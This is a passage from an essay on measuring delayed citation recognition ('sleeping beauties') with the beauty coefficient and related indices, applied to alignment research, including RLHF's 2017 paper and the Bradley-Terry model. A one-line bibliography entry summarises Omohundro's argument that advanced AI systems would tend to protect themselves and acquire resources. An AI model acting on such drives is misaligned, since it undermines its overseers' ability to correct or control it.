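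Both invented papers would be in the top 1 percent, even though one of them had 20 citations in its fourth year. A B of 55 is some evidence that a paper was recognized late, but it isn't evidence that the paper was neglected.

To check whether high B values could arise by chance, Ke and colleagues randomly swapped citations between papers in the physics data. Each paper kept its total number of citations, and no paper could cite one published later. The highest B after the swaps was 30, whereas one real physics paper, published in 1951, had a B of 1,722. A simulation of cumulative advantage also did not produce the extreme values. The long delays in recognition therefore need another explanation, which these tests don't identify.

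Part of the explanation is that researchers in other fields discover the papers. Most of the top 1,000 got at least three quarters of their citations from outside their own field. Three of the fifteen papers with the highest B in Web of Science had appeared in *Physical Review*, yet were not among the top papers in the physics data, which count only citations from the society's journals. One of the three, Arthur Patterson's 1939 paper on measuring the size of small crystals with X-rays, ranked third in all of science. It was probably missing from the top physics papers because most of its citations came from journals in other fields. An alignment corpus that counts only citations from alignment papers will miss late recognition of this kind, while one that counts all citations may show an awakening that alignment researchers had no part in.

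The link with other disciplines may partly result from how B is calculated. A paper that a large discipline adopts can reach a much higher citation peak than one that stays in a small field, and a higher peak raises B. Ranking by B therefore favours papers that moved into larger fields, even if recognition came just as late for papers that stayed in their original field.

### Finding the prince

To find out what triggered a paper's awakening, Ke and colleagues looked at co-citation, the appearance of two papers in the same reference list. For Zachary's 1977 study, this points to a paper by Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman, who used his data to test a method for finding communities in networks. Dey and colleagues turned the idea into a rule for identifying a sleeping beauty's "prince". Among the papers that cite the sleeping beauty within three years before or after its awakening, they choose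 the one that later papers most often cite together with it. By this rule, a 1990 tutorial on speech recognition was the prince of a 1973 paper on the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most likely sequence of hidden states behind a series of observations.

A rule like this identifies a prince whenever anyone cited the paper during those years, even if the real cause of the late recognition was new equipment or a change in the field. It would also fail to identify van Raan's 2004 paper as the prince of Garfield's 1980 essay, because van Raan didn't cite the essay.

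The two studies also disagree about what awakened Garfield's 1955 paper on citation indexing. Dey and colleagues credit Jon Kleinberg's 1999 paper on ranking web pages, which cited Garfield's. Ke and colleagues credit Garfield's own later articles on the journal impact factor, which Kleinberg and others cited. Co-citation shows that people read the papers together, but not which one led readers to the other. For an alignment paper, a better way to find out would be to read how the first few papers that cite it after the awakening introduce it, or to ask their authors.

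### Measures that rank papers differently

Ye and Bornmann proposed a measure that can identify both early and late recognition. They draw a line from a starting point at zero to a peak in the citation curve and measure its angle with the time axis. The angle is arctan(c/t), where c is the number of citations at the peak and t is the number of years to reach it. They do this for the highest point in each half of a paper's history. A steep early angle suggests quick recognition, and a late peak after years of few citations suggests a sleeping beauty.

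The angle doesn't measure length of sleep very well, because a later peak with the same number of citations gives a smaller angle. A peak of 60 citations gives 83 degrees if it comes after seven years and 63 degrees if it comes after thirty. Large peaks are also hard to tell apart. After seven years, a peak of 600 citations gives 89 degrees, only six more than a peak of 60.

The late angle and B can rank the same papers differently. Ye and Bornmann list seven especially pronounced sleeping beauties among 166,870 natural science articles from 1980. Of the seven, a report on an Ebola outbreak in Zaire had the largest late angle, 40 degrees, but the second-lowest B, 101. A theoretical physics paper by Alexander Vilenkin had the highest B, 335, with a late angle of 35 degrees.

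The angle is most useful for papers with two citation peaks. A paper on Saturn's magnetosphere drew many citations at first, then few, until they picked up again fifteen to twenty years after publication. Its B was only 0.32, because B is calculated only from citations up to the highest peak, which came early. The two angles record both peaks. This could matter in alignment, where a forum post might get a week of discussion and a few early citations, then go unmentioned until someone runs the experiment it proposed.

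Ye and Bornmann still needed thresholds to classify papers. They counted a paper as a typical sleeping beauty if its late angle was above 5 degrees, it received more than 20 citations in the four years around its late peak, it averaged at most two citations a year while asleep, and its early and late peaks were at least ten years apart. They found 126 such papers, or about 0.08 percent. Another 5,718, or 3.4 percent, met their criteria for quick recognition followed by a decline.

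A different kind of index uses cumulative citations. For each year, it takes the share of the paper's total citations received by the end of that year and subtracts it from the value of a straight line running from the first year's share to 100 percent in the last year of data. The index is the sum of these differences. It is zero if citations arrive at a constant rate and positive if most arrive late. For the first invented paper it is about 2.27, and it would be 3 if every citation had come in the last year.

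This index handles some differences in timing better than B does. Suppose two papers both peak at 20 citations in year 10. The first also receives five citations in year 2, the second receives five in year 8, and neither receives any others. A measure of delay should give the second paper the higher score because its citations came later.

| | Five citations in year 2 | Five citations in year 8 |
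|---|---|---|
| Beauty coefficient | 85.8 | 76.2 |
| Cumulative index | 2.9 | 4.1 |

B gives the wrong order because citations in year 8 reduce the sum more than citations in year 2, when the line is much lower. This example shows that, for the same total, later citations don't always produce a higher B, although Ke and colleagues write that they do.

The cumulative index has its own problem with papers whose citations grow steadily. A paper whose annual citations rise by one each year from 0 to 10 has a B of zero, but its cumulative index is 1.5 out of a possible 4.5 because most of its citations are recent, even though it never had a dormant period. Multiplying every count by ten doesn't change the cumulative index, so it needs a measure of depth alongside it as much as B does.

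Researchers haven't settled on a standard. In 2023, Yadav, Scholz and Pervin proposed another coefficient in *Revisiting Sleeping Beauties in Science* because the existing ones relied on thresholds or gave inconsistent values. For alignment research, reporting B together with the early citation rate is a reasonable first choice, because both are easy to calculate and B allows comparison with the 22 million papers. If the cumulative index gives a very different ranking, the raw citation curves will usually show why.

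### Citation profiles in computer science

Computer science is the closest large field to alignment for which researchers have measured these patterns. Chakraborty, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *On the Categorization of Scientific Citation Profiles in Computer Science*, analysed more than 1.5 million papers published between 1970 and 2010. For papers with at least ten years of citations, they averaged the counts over five-year periods to smooth them and divided each curve by its highest value. They counted a local high point as a peak if it reached at least 75 percent of the highest one, and merged peaks no more than two years apart.

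| Profile | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| One peak within five years, but not in the first | 25.2% |
| Several peaks | 23.5% |
| One peak more than five years after publication | 3.7% |
| Peak in the first year, then steady decline | 1.6% |
| Steady increase | 1.2% |
| Too few citations to classify | 44.8% |

The 3.7 percent leaves out the deepest sleepers, so it can't be taken as the share of sleeping beauties. Chakraborty and colleagues put papers with ten or fewer citations in their first ten years into the last group. That is an average of at most one citation a year, the same limit van Raan sets for a deep sleep. The papers with a late peak also had few citations at first, but each had collected more than ten within its first ten years. When Chakraborty and colleagues followed papers from their tenth to their twentieth year, many from the last group became steady risers.

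Late recognition was more common in journals than at conferences. About 60 percent of the papers with a single late peak came from journals, while about 64 percent of those with a single early peak came from conferences. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that conference papers get quick publicity that soon fades. Alignment researchers publish mostly at conferences, as preprints and on forums, so their work might follow a similar pattern. But authors choose where to send different kinds of work, so moving a paper from a conference to a journal wouldn't necessarily delay its recognition.

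Self-citations had little effect on the profiles of late-peaking papers. *On the categorization of scientific citation profiles in computer sciences* (2015), a preprint of the same study, reports that 86 percent of them kept their profile without self-citations, compared with 41 percent of papers whose citations declined from the first year.

Dey and colleagues looked for sleeping beauties in the same data source, starting with the 178,383 computer science papers that had at least 20 citations by 2011. They smoothed the citation counts in a similar way, then counted a paper as a sleeping beauty if its citations stayed below 20 percent of their peak throughout its first ten years. This gave 5,086 papers, or 2.85 percent. Changing the limit by five percentage points or the period by two years gave much the same set.

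Their limit is relative to each paper's own peak, so it has the same weakness as B. A popular paper might pass because it later became even more popular, so they checked the raw counts. None of the 5,086 papers had more than 50 citations in its first ten years. That rules out famous papers but still allows an average of five citations a year, well above van Raan's limit. Smoothing also blurs the start of an awakening. For the first invented paper, a five-year average centred on year 4 includes the 10 and 40 citations of the next two years, which raises the figure for year 4 from 2 to 11.

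About 44 percent of the sleeping beauties peaked once after waking and then declined, 38 percent had several peaks, and 18 percent were still rising in 2011. A quarter of them had at least 100 citations, compared with less than 11 percent of all papers in the sample. This doesn't mean that a slow start helps, because a paper with few citations in its first decade could enter the sample only if it did well later, whereas a paper with early success could qualify and then fade.

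Sleeping beauties made up 0.69 percent of papers in algorithms and theory, 0.21 percent in artificial intelligence, and 0.23 percent in machine learning and pattern recognition. Algorithms and theory produced almost a third of all sleeping beauties. The data end in 2011, before the deep learning boom, so these percentages are a poor guide to AI papers written since, but the reasons these papers were eventually recognized may still apply. Dey and colleagues found that the typical sleeping beauty proposed a general method, which others later extended within the subfield or applied elsewhere. Of the 77 papers with citations from only one subfield, more than three quarters were in natural language and speech.

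Dey and colleagues also ran two earlier methods on their data. One identified 169,209 sleeping beauties, or 95 percent of the sample, which is too many for a useful definition of an unusual paper. The other identified 38,570. Their own criteria selected 5,086, and they concluded that these criteria were stricter, but this explains only part of the difference. A stricter version of the second method should select papers from within its 38,570. Only 465 of the 5,086 were among them, so the two methods were mostly measuring different things.

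Van Raan's figure for the field is about 0.03 percent, compared with 3.7 and 2.85 percent in the other two studies. He defined sleeping beauties as papers that received one citation a year or less for ten years and then at least five a year for a decade, and found 367 among 1,155,532 engineering and computer science papers that had slept. Published percentages from different studies aren't comparable, so finding out whether delayed recognition is more common in alignment than in computer science requires applying the same rule to both, with the same minimum number of citations.

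### Papers that have not yet peaked

B uses the highest count so far as the peak. This is usually right for an old paper, but a young paper's real peak may still be ahead, and B can change a lot when it comes. The values below are B for the first invented paper, calculated at the end of each year from year 4.

| Last year of data | B | Awakening year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | none |
| 5 | 9.0 | 4 |
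| 6 | 41.7 | 4 |
| 7 | 55.3 | 5 |

In year 4 the paper looked like any other paper with few citations because there was no later peak to compare them with. Three years later its beauty coefficient (B) would have ranked in the top 1 percent of Ke and colleagues' data. If citations rose to 80 in year 8, B would reach 65.7. A low B therefore doesn't show whether a young paper will be recognized later.

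A new peak can lower B. A paper with 0, 1 and 10 citations in its first three years has a B of 4, which suggests a slight delay. If it then gets 10 citations every year until year 9 and 11 in year 10, the line becomes much flatter and B turns negative, because the early increase now counts as an ordinary rise to a steady citation rate.

Young papers also can't reach very high values of B. If a paper has no citations before its peak, B equals the peak count times (m − 1)/2. With a peak in year 5 (m = 5), B is twice the peak count, so the paper would need 1,129 citations that year to match the Einstein–Podolsky–Rosen paper. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that comparing papers of different ages may be unfair for this reason. An alignment paper from 2019 should be compared with other 2019 papers over the same number of years. Even then, B tends to be higher in a growing field, where every paper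 gets more citations in later years.

Unfinished citation curves are common even in large, old datasets. Of the Web of Science papers whose yearly citations had not dropped to half their peak by 2011, roughly 60 percent had their highest count in that year, so B was still provisional for more than a million papers. The share would be far higher in a field where most papers are less than ten years old.

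One response is to leave such papers out. *Modeling Citation Trajectories of Scientific Papers* (2020) counts a paper as a late riser only if its single peak comes more than five years after publication and not in the last year of data. This avoids naming a peak too early, but in alignment it would remove many of the papers that are awakening now. It's better to keep them, mark their B as provisional, and treat papers with no awakening as right-censored rather than as failures. The last year of data should also be complete. A download from October 2026 contains only part of that year's citations, so a paper still rising steeply could appear to have peaked in 2025.

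## How to separate late recognition from the growth of the field

The growth of a field can be enough to make a paper look like a sleeping beauty. Suppose an invented field publishes 100 papers in the year a certain paper appears, then doubles its output every year. If 1 percent of the field's papers cite that paper each year, its citation curve looks like this:

| Year | Papers in the field | Citations | Line | Contribution to B |
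|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 200 | 2 | 19.1 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 400 | 4 | 37.3 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 800 | 8 | 55.4 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 16 | 73.6 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 32 | 91.7 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 6,400 | 64 | 109.9 | 0.7 |
| 7 | 12,800 | 128 | 128.0 | 0.0 |

The last column adds up to a B of about 29, not far below the 33 that marked the top 1 percent of papers in Ke and colleagues' data. The formula for the awakening year gives year 5. But an author was equally likely to cite the paper in every year from 0 to 7.

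Field normalisation removes this effect by dividing each year's citations by a measure of the field's size. In the example, the result is 1 in 100 every year, so the curve is flat and B is 0. For a real alignment paper, the correction depends on how fast the field grew, and estimates of that growth vary widely.

### How fast safety research has grown

The broadest estimates come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. ETO defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems do what they are meant to do, with minimal harmful side effects, under real-world conditions. This includes robustness, explainability and bias as well as alignment. Staff labelled a sample of articles by hand and used a classifier to label the rest.

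ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2 percent of all AI research. Yearly output grew by 312 percent over that period, or about 33 percent a year. Safety articles averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles overall. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, covered 2017 to 2022 and reported averages of 33 and 16.

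The latest edition covers 2019 to 2024. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors, 21 percent of the total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine as roughly a tenth of AI research, so safety would now be close to 3 percent of AI research. Both results are estimates from rounded figures. In the edition's safety tables, American articles average 48 citations, Chinese ones 36 and Indian ones 13, but the tables give no citation figure for AI as a whole.

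Averages like these are a poor guide to a typical paper. Of the American articles, 1,643 (14 percent) rank in the most-cited tenth of safety articles from their year. They average 235 citations each and account for about two thirds of the citations to American articles.

A 2026 count of AI safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, shows much faster growth. A language model classified 2,328 of the 55,794 papers the conferences had accepted since 2019 as AI safety, based on their titles and abstracts.

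| Year | Safety papers | Safety as a share of all papers | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

From 2019 to 2025 the number of safety papers rose 83-fold, slightly more than doubling each year. The difference in time periods explains only a little of the gap with ETO, because the conference count was already growing by about 83 percent a year between 2019 and 2023.

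Different definitions explain more of the gap between the two counts, since the conference count puts explainability, reliability and fairness in separate classes, while ETO includes most of that work. If ETO's articles grew at a steady rate, there were about 3,300 of them in 2018, and a field of that size can't easily grow 83-fold in six years, as the conference count did. The conferences also accepted 4.5 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, so safety's share of them rose only 18-fold. Some of that rise may be work that would once have appeared on a forum or as a preprint. The classifier may also have missed some 2019 papers that address the same problems in older vocabulary.

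### What to divide by

Whether a paper counts as a sleeping beauty can depend on the growth rate chosen. The first invented paper in the previous section received 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 10, 40 and 60 citations and had a B of 55.3. The table below shows its B after field normalisation, assuming steady growth at each of the measured rates. Each year's citations are multiplied by how many times larger the field was in the final year than in the year of the citations, which keeps the results on the scale of ordinary citation counts.

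| Measure of the field | Growth per year | B |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.3 |
| All papers at the three conferences | 29% | 17.1 |
| ETO's safety articles | 33% | 14.6 |
| Safety papers at the three conferences | about 100% | 2.3 |

With the field doubling each year, the adjusted curve is 0, 64, 32, 32, 16, 40, 80, 60, and the delay almost disappears. But the early part of this curve is very unreliable. The 64 is a single citation from year 1, and if the database had missed it, B would be 16.4 instead of 2.3. Without normalisation, the same error would raise B only from 55.3 to 56.3. When a paper has only one or two early citations, it's better to pool the first few years than to adjust each one.

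The scale also affects B, because its formula divides by 1 whenever a yearly value is below 1. Adjusting the same curve to the field's size in year 0 makes every value smaller than 1 and gives a B of 0.1. A study should state which year's field size it used and apply it to every paper.

Researchers also have to choose which field to measure. For alignment, the most direct choice is to count only citations from alignment papers and divide them by the number of alignment papers published that year. This shows whether alignment researchers became more likely to cite the work, but it misses any influence on other fields and can hide success within alignment. If a neglected method suddenly attracts hundreds of new researchers, their papers enlarge the denominator, so the method's citation rate may barely change even though the method is the reason the field grew.

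Dividing by all machine-learning papers avoids that problem, since no alignment paper can much change how many there are. But the resulting curve still includes most of alignment's growth. A paper cited by a constant share of safety papers at the three conferences would appear to rise 18-fold between 2019 and 2025. This denominator is therefore suitable for measuring whether machine learning as a whole noticed a paper, but it is misleading about whether alignment researchers changed their minds.

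Neither measure corrects for citation inflation, the rise in citations that comes from longer reference lists. *Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) studied about 71,500 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. The average paper had 42 percent more references in 2021 than in 2014. The study suggests that looser page limits and more experiments partly explain the increase. Authors with room for more references can cite papers they would have left out of a shorter list.

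Dividing a paper's citations by the total number of references in the field's papers corrects for longer reference lists. It also partly cancels database errors, because a database that misses a third of all references tends to miss a third of the paper's citations too. The drawback is that longer lists may reflect wider reading. If 1 percent of papers keep citing a work while their reference lists grow by 42 percent, the work's share of references falls by about 30 percent, so its curve declines even though readers haven't lost interest.

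A different approach compares a paper only with others of the same age. ETO does this for its "top-cited" articles, the most-cited 10% from each publication year. Total citations don't show when a paper was cited, but a researcher can rank the papers by the citations they received in each later year and see whether one climbs from the 20th percentile to the 95th. This needs no estimate of the field's growth, but it can't detect late recognition that a whole group of papers shares. If a new kind of AI system made most alignment papers from 2017 relevant at once, all their citations would rise and their ranks would stay the same. Ranks are also imprecise in small groups. The three conferences had only nine safety papers in 2019, so each place in the ranking is worth 11 percentiles, and papers with no citations all tie for last.

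The best main measure of late recognition within alignment is the share of alignment papers that cite the work, as long as the study also reports the raw counts. The case for late recognition is much stronger when both the share and the raw count rise late than when only the raw count does. The percentile is a useful check when there is no agreed estimate of the field's size.

### How growth changes attention

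Several studies suggest that authors in large fields choose their references differently from authors in small ones, whereas field normalisation assumes that they choose them similarly.

In *Attention decay in science* (2015), Della Briotta Parolo, Pan and colleagues measured how quickly citations fall after their peak in medicine, molecular biology, chemistry and physics. They defined a paper's half-life by the last year in which it received at least half its peak number of citations. Half-lives shortened steadily over the decades, but the number of papers a discipline published during a half-life stayed roughly constant, with a slight rise in medicine and biology. They concluded that attention depends on how much new work appears rather than on time.

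That result depends partly on how the half-life is defined. When Della Briotta Parolo and colleagues ended it at the first drop below half the peak instead of the last year above it, the number of papers per half-life increased over time. They also acknowledge that whole disciplines may be the wrong unit, since a scholar mostly follows the literature on one topic.

If the conclusion of Della Briotta Parolo and colleagues holds in alignment, a study should measure how long a paper went unnoticed by the number of papers published in that time, as well as in years. The three conferences accepted 215 safety papers from 2019 to 2023, then 370 in 2024 alone. A 2019 paper that nobody cited before 2024 had been neglected for five years, but most of the researchers who might have cited it had not yet written anything. Its lack of early citations is therefore weak evidence against it. A 2025 paper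 has the opposite problem, because a thousand newer papers can compete with it within a year. However, Della Briotta Parolo and colleagues studied papers after their citations had peaked, so their data don't show how quickly a paper that never peaked loses its chance of recognition.

The most-cited papers also seem to change less often in large fields. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, and compared each subject's 50 most-cited papers in one year with those in the next. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.25 in a subject with 1,000 new papers a year and 0.74 in one with 100,000. In the largest subjects, the top 1 percent of papers received, on average, as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just below them received about 17 percent fewer.

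Chu and Evans found that, among papers that ever reached the most-cited 0.1 percent of their subject, the median time to get there was about nine years in a subject with 1,000 papers a year and less than one year in a subject with 100,000. Slow rises to the top were thus typical in small fields and rare in large ones. Chu and Evans think that overloaded readers fall back on papers they already know, and that too many new ideas at once keep any one of them from spreading.

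Alignment is still small by this standard. It averages about 9,000 articles a year under ETO's broad definition, and the conference count was only about 1,000 in its latest year. AI as a whole produces more than 300,000 a year. A neglected alignment paper may therefore still gain recognition gradually among alignment researchers, as one reader after another finds it in a reference list. In machine learning at large, it would probably need a prominent paper or system to bring it sudden attention.

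Field size may not be the cause. The main rival explanation in Chu and Evans's *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* is that young fields try many directions until they settle on a productive set of papers, which then attracts more researchers. Chu and Evans found that size still mattered after they accounted for time, but they couldn't rule this explanation out. Both explanations lead to the same forecast for alignment, since the field is getting larger and older.

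Authors in fast-moving fields also cite little old work. Singh and colleagues found that about 62 percent of the papers cited in language processing were from the previous five years. The share that were at least ten years old peaked at about 30 percent in 2014 and fell to about 17.5 percent in 2021. But the average paper had 42 percent more references, so the number of old references per paper fell by only about a sixth.

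Singh and colleagues worry that the field is forgetting good work, but Nguyen and Eger disagree in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (2024). They examined about 300,000 preprints from 15 fields and found the same trend across AI, where the average age of references fell from more than 12 years in 2013 to less than 7 in 2022. They attribute the trend to how quickly these fields produce new knowledge.

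Arithmetic supports part of their argument. In a field that has long grown by 33 percent a year, papers at least ten years old make up only about 6 percent of the literature. Authors who picked references at random would cite old work even less than language-processing authors do. But a neglected paper's chances of being found depend on how many people might look for it, and that number can rise even as old work's share of references falls. If alignment authors cite as language-processing authors do, an overlooked 2016 paper now competes for about a sixth of the places in each reference list, but there are far more lists than before. Most references to old work probably go to papers that are already famous.

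### Reference lists written with language models

Authors increasingly use language models to find references and draft literature reviews. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly suggest that these models are biased toward papers that already have many citations, which would make it harder for a neglected paper to gain recognition.

In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 1,746 language-processing papers from 2025 conferences and hid the sentences that contained citations. They asked six models to replace each hidden sentence with a new one that cited the same number of real references. The papers appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't simply recall the answers. For references that supported a claim, the models chose papers with up to 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors chose. The gap was much smaller for references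 to competing or contradictory work, where two of the models chose less-cited papers than the human authors did.

People in the study used such contrasting references to bring in recent and less-known papers. The models wrote fewer of them and used them to cite work 1.6 to 3.3 years older, which could remove one of the ways an obscure paper gets its first citations. But human authors cited themselves or direct collaborators in 7 to 10 percent of cases, and the models did so in fewer than 2 percent. That difference might help an alignment researcher with few connections.

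These comparisons cover only references that Liu and colleagues could match to a real record. They matched 87 percent of the human references but 40 to 82 percent of the models' references, partly because models sometimes invent papers.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) also found that models cite famous work disproportionately. The real references that ten models produced had median citation counts between 359 and 1,132, compared with field medians between 50 and 100. This comparison overstates how much the models differ from people, because human authors also cite well-known papers more often than average ones.

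The evidence on age is less consistent. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises earlier experiments by Andres Algaba and colleagues in which models favoured highly cited papers but also more recent ones. It's therefore unclear whether models disadvantage older papers as well as obscure ones.

AI models cite some papers more than others even when citation counts are hidden. For *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues showed eleven models random sets of 30 papers on knowledge distillation, a way to train a small model to imitate a larger one. The models saw real titles and abstracts but false authors and dates, and could cite at most ten papers from each set. The 12 most popular of the 120 papers received 23 to 30 percent of each model's citations, compared with 15.6 percent if the models had chosen at random. Each model left between 2 and 20 papers uncited,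 although each paper appeared about 30 times.

Models from different companies largely agreed on the favourites, so asking several of them would not help a rejected paper much. Eight human experts who did part of the same task showed no clear shared preference, but one of them did most of the work, so this is weak evidence about experts in general. All the papers actually had between 50 and 500 citations, so the experiment doesn't show how models would treat an uncited paper, or whether the favourites already had more citations.

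None of these studies measured what authors finally published, and none used alignment papers. Their results suggest that a neglected alignment paper is least likely to be cited when an author asks a model to list references from memory. It is more likely to be cited if the model first searches the literature and reads the abstracts, though a paper whose abstract models tend to pass over could be left out repeatedly. Models could also distort the citation curves. If they add extra citations to papers that have just become well known, recent awakenings will look steeper than older ones, and dividing citations by the size of the field won't remove the difference.

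## What the citation histories of known alignment papers show

Most alignment researchers would recognise the following eight works, three of which appeared before alignment was an established field.

- Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry (1952) set out a statistical model that turns choices between pairs of items into a score for each item.
- Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, warned that a machine could achieve the goal people gave it at the expense of what they actually wanted.
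- Stephen Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) argued that advanced AI systems with very different goals would all tend to protect themselves and acquire resources.
- Amodei and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described practical research problems about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour, in machine-learning systems.
- Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined value alignment as a game in which a human and a robot share the human's reward function, but the robot doesn't know at first what it is.
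- Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, trained agents on a reward learned from people's choices between short clips of behaviour.
- Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in "AI safety via debate" (2018) that two AI systems argue against each other while a human judges.
- Evan Hubinger and colleagues asked in "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) what happens if a trained model pursues an objective of its own that differs from the one used in training.

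Calculating a beauty coefficient (B) or an awakening year for these works requires dated lists of the works that cite them. The evidence below includes neither these lists nor dated citation totals, so the shapes of the eight citation curves are unknown. Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* has only undated totals from 2020. In 2026, OpenAlex's ready-made counts go back ten years, which covers nearly the whole history of the five recent papers but leaves out the first nine years of Omohundro's paper and the first 65 of Bradley and Terry's.

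Other dated evidence, such as launch announcements, follow-up papers and a 2026 ranking, still rules out some possible histories.

### Was the 2017 preferences paper ever neglected?

The 2017 paper introduced the form of RLHF that language-model developers later adopted. An agent acts in a video game or a simulated task, and a person repeatedly picks the better of two short clips of its behaviour. A neural network learns to predict a reward that fits those choices. The agent trains to maximise the predicted reward while the person keeps comparing new clips.

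Van Raan's milder kind of sleep allows up to two citations a year, or ten over the five calendar years from 2017 to 2021. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes further work on reward modelling that expanded the method soon afterwards. Christiano's *Publications* lists three papers that applied the method to language models: fine-tuning them from human preferences (2019), summarising text (2020), and summarising whole books (2021). People were therefore using the method throughout the years when it might have been asleep.

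However, each of these three papers shares at least two authors with the 2017 paper. Van Raan excluded self-citations during the sleep, so none of the three would count towards his limit. They are evidence that the original team kept working on the idea, but they don't indicate how many other researchers had noticed it. The 2017 paper very probably passed ten outside citations well before 2021, since it appeared at NeurIPS and had authors at two leading laboratories, but only a count can confirm this.

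Riedel and Deibel's spreadsheet covers OpenAI and DeepMind, so it should include the 2017 paper's citation total as of 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A total in the hundreds would show that the paper was well cited before most of the language-model boom, while a total below ten would make it a sleeping beauty. Subtracting the 2020 total from a current Google Scholar total would give the number of citations added since then, but wouldn't show when citations rose within either period.

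Paper Digest's *Certificate of Recognition* (2026) ranks the paper 15th among those from NeurIPS 2017, based on citations in research papers and granted patents. The growth of machine learning can't explain the high rank, because all the papers compared are the same age and come from the same conference. But a paper could rank 15th now whether it climbed steadily or went uncited until 2022. An older edition of the ranking would help to distinguish these cases. A rank of 20th in 2020 would mean the paper was an early success, while a rank of 300th would mean most of its recognition came later.

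### What made the preferences paper more prominent

RLHF became more important with the rise of language models. Slides from 2023 for a UT Austin robot-learning course cover the 2017 paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They call its algorithmic contribution "not significant" but credit it with applying deep reinforcement learning to earlier ideas and introducing RLHF to more researchers. They attribute RLHF's importance today to large language models.

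The timing suggests that new technology mattered more than any single later paper. The 2019 paper had already applied the method to language models, but few people outside the laboratories could use such models then. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used RLHF to train language models to follow instructions. ChatGPT, trained in a similar way, came out that November, and people building chatbots then had a practical reason to learn the method.

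Ouyang and colleagues helped turn a method known among reinforcement-learning researchers into a standard one. Under the co-citation rule of Dey and colleagues, their paper would be a strong candidate for the prince, but that role doesn't apply here because the 2017 paper never slept. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a statistical review, cites the two papers side by side as an example of the new interest in the model from machine learning, though a single shared citation is little evidence of what other authors do.

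The growth of the field would also explain part of any rise in the paper's citations. ETO estimates that the number of safety articles published each year grew by 313 percent from 2017 to 2022, which would by itself multiply the paper's citations from those articles by about 4.1. ETO also found an especially large jump in safety research in 2023, when citations to RLHF work would be expected to rise. If the paper's raw citation count doubled that year, it would therefore be weaker evidence of new recognition than the doubling alone suggests.

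Dividing by the number of safety articles would also be misleading unless the study counted only citations from those articles. Many authors who cite the 2017 paper train language models and wouldn't describe their work as safety research. The numerator would include their citations but the denominator would leave out their papers, so the 2017 paper would seem to be becoming more popular among safety researchers even if all the new citations came from outside the field.

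### Bradley and Terry's model

Bradley and Terry's model gives each item a score, and the difference between two scores determines how likely people are to prefer one item to the other. If the scores are s₁ and s₂, the probability that a person chooses the first is

P = e^(s₁) / [e^(s₁) + e^(s₂)].

Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of two gives 88 percent. A statistician works backwards from the observed choices to the scores that make those choices most likely. In the 2017 preferences paper, a clip's score is the sum of the rewards the network predicts for each moment. Language model developers score each answer in the same way.

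The model had many users long before this. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model*, researchers have used it widely in psychometrics (the measurement of mental traits), social choice and sports analytics, and machine-learning researchers became interested recently. The recent interest therefore comes from a new group of researchers who use the model for a new purpose. AI researchers are also interested in it for a reason unrelated to training. Chatbot Arena, a public platform where people compare answers from two language models, has gathered millions of comparisons, and statisticians use models of this type to turn them into rankings.

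A paper with this history could get a very high B without ever having been neglected. Suppose a paper receives the same number of citations, k, every year until a single peak of p citations in year m. If k is at least 1, the formula for B simplifies to

B = (p/k − 1) × (m − 1)/2.

If the paper's citations peak after 70 years at ten times their usual rate, B is about 310, whether that usual rate is 5 citations a year or 500. This is close to 318, the cutoff for the top 1,000 of the 22 million papers in Ke and colleagues' data.

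If the same tenfold jump came after eight years, as for a 2017 paper that peaked in 2025, B would be only 31.5, just below the top 1 percent. These curves are invented, and the real ones may look quite different, but they show that the difference in B between Bradley and Terry's paper and the 2017 paper would mostly reflect the 65 years between them.

Field normalisation would affect the two papers differently. A field that grows by 33 percent a year is 9.8 times as large after eight years, so a tenfold increase in citations would leave the 2017 paper's share almost unchanged. The 1952 paper can't be normalised against a single field, because its readers include psychologists, sports statisticians and computer scientists. A researcher would need to split its citations by discipline and compare each group with the size of that discipline's literature, which would also show whether interest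 rose in every discipline or only in machine learning.

Ernst Zermelo introduced the Bradley-Terry model in 1929, 23 years before Bradley and Terry, but it is usually named only after them, so his paper is a better candidate for a sleeping beauty than theirs. Authors who use the model today might cite a recent textbook or the 2017 preferences paper instead of either original, just as people used Pearson's method for decades without citing him.

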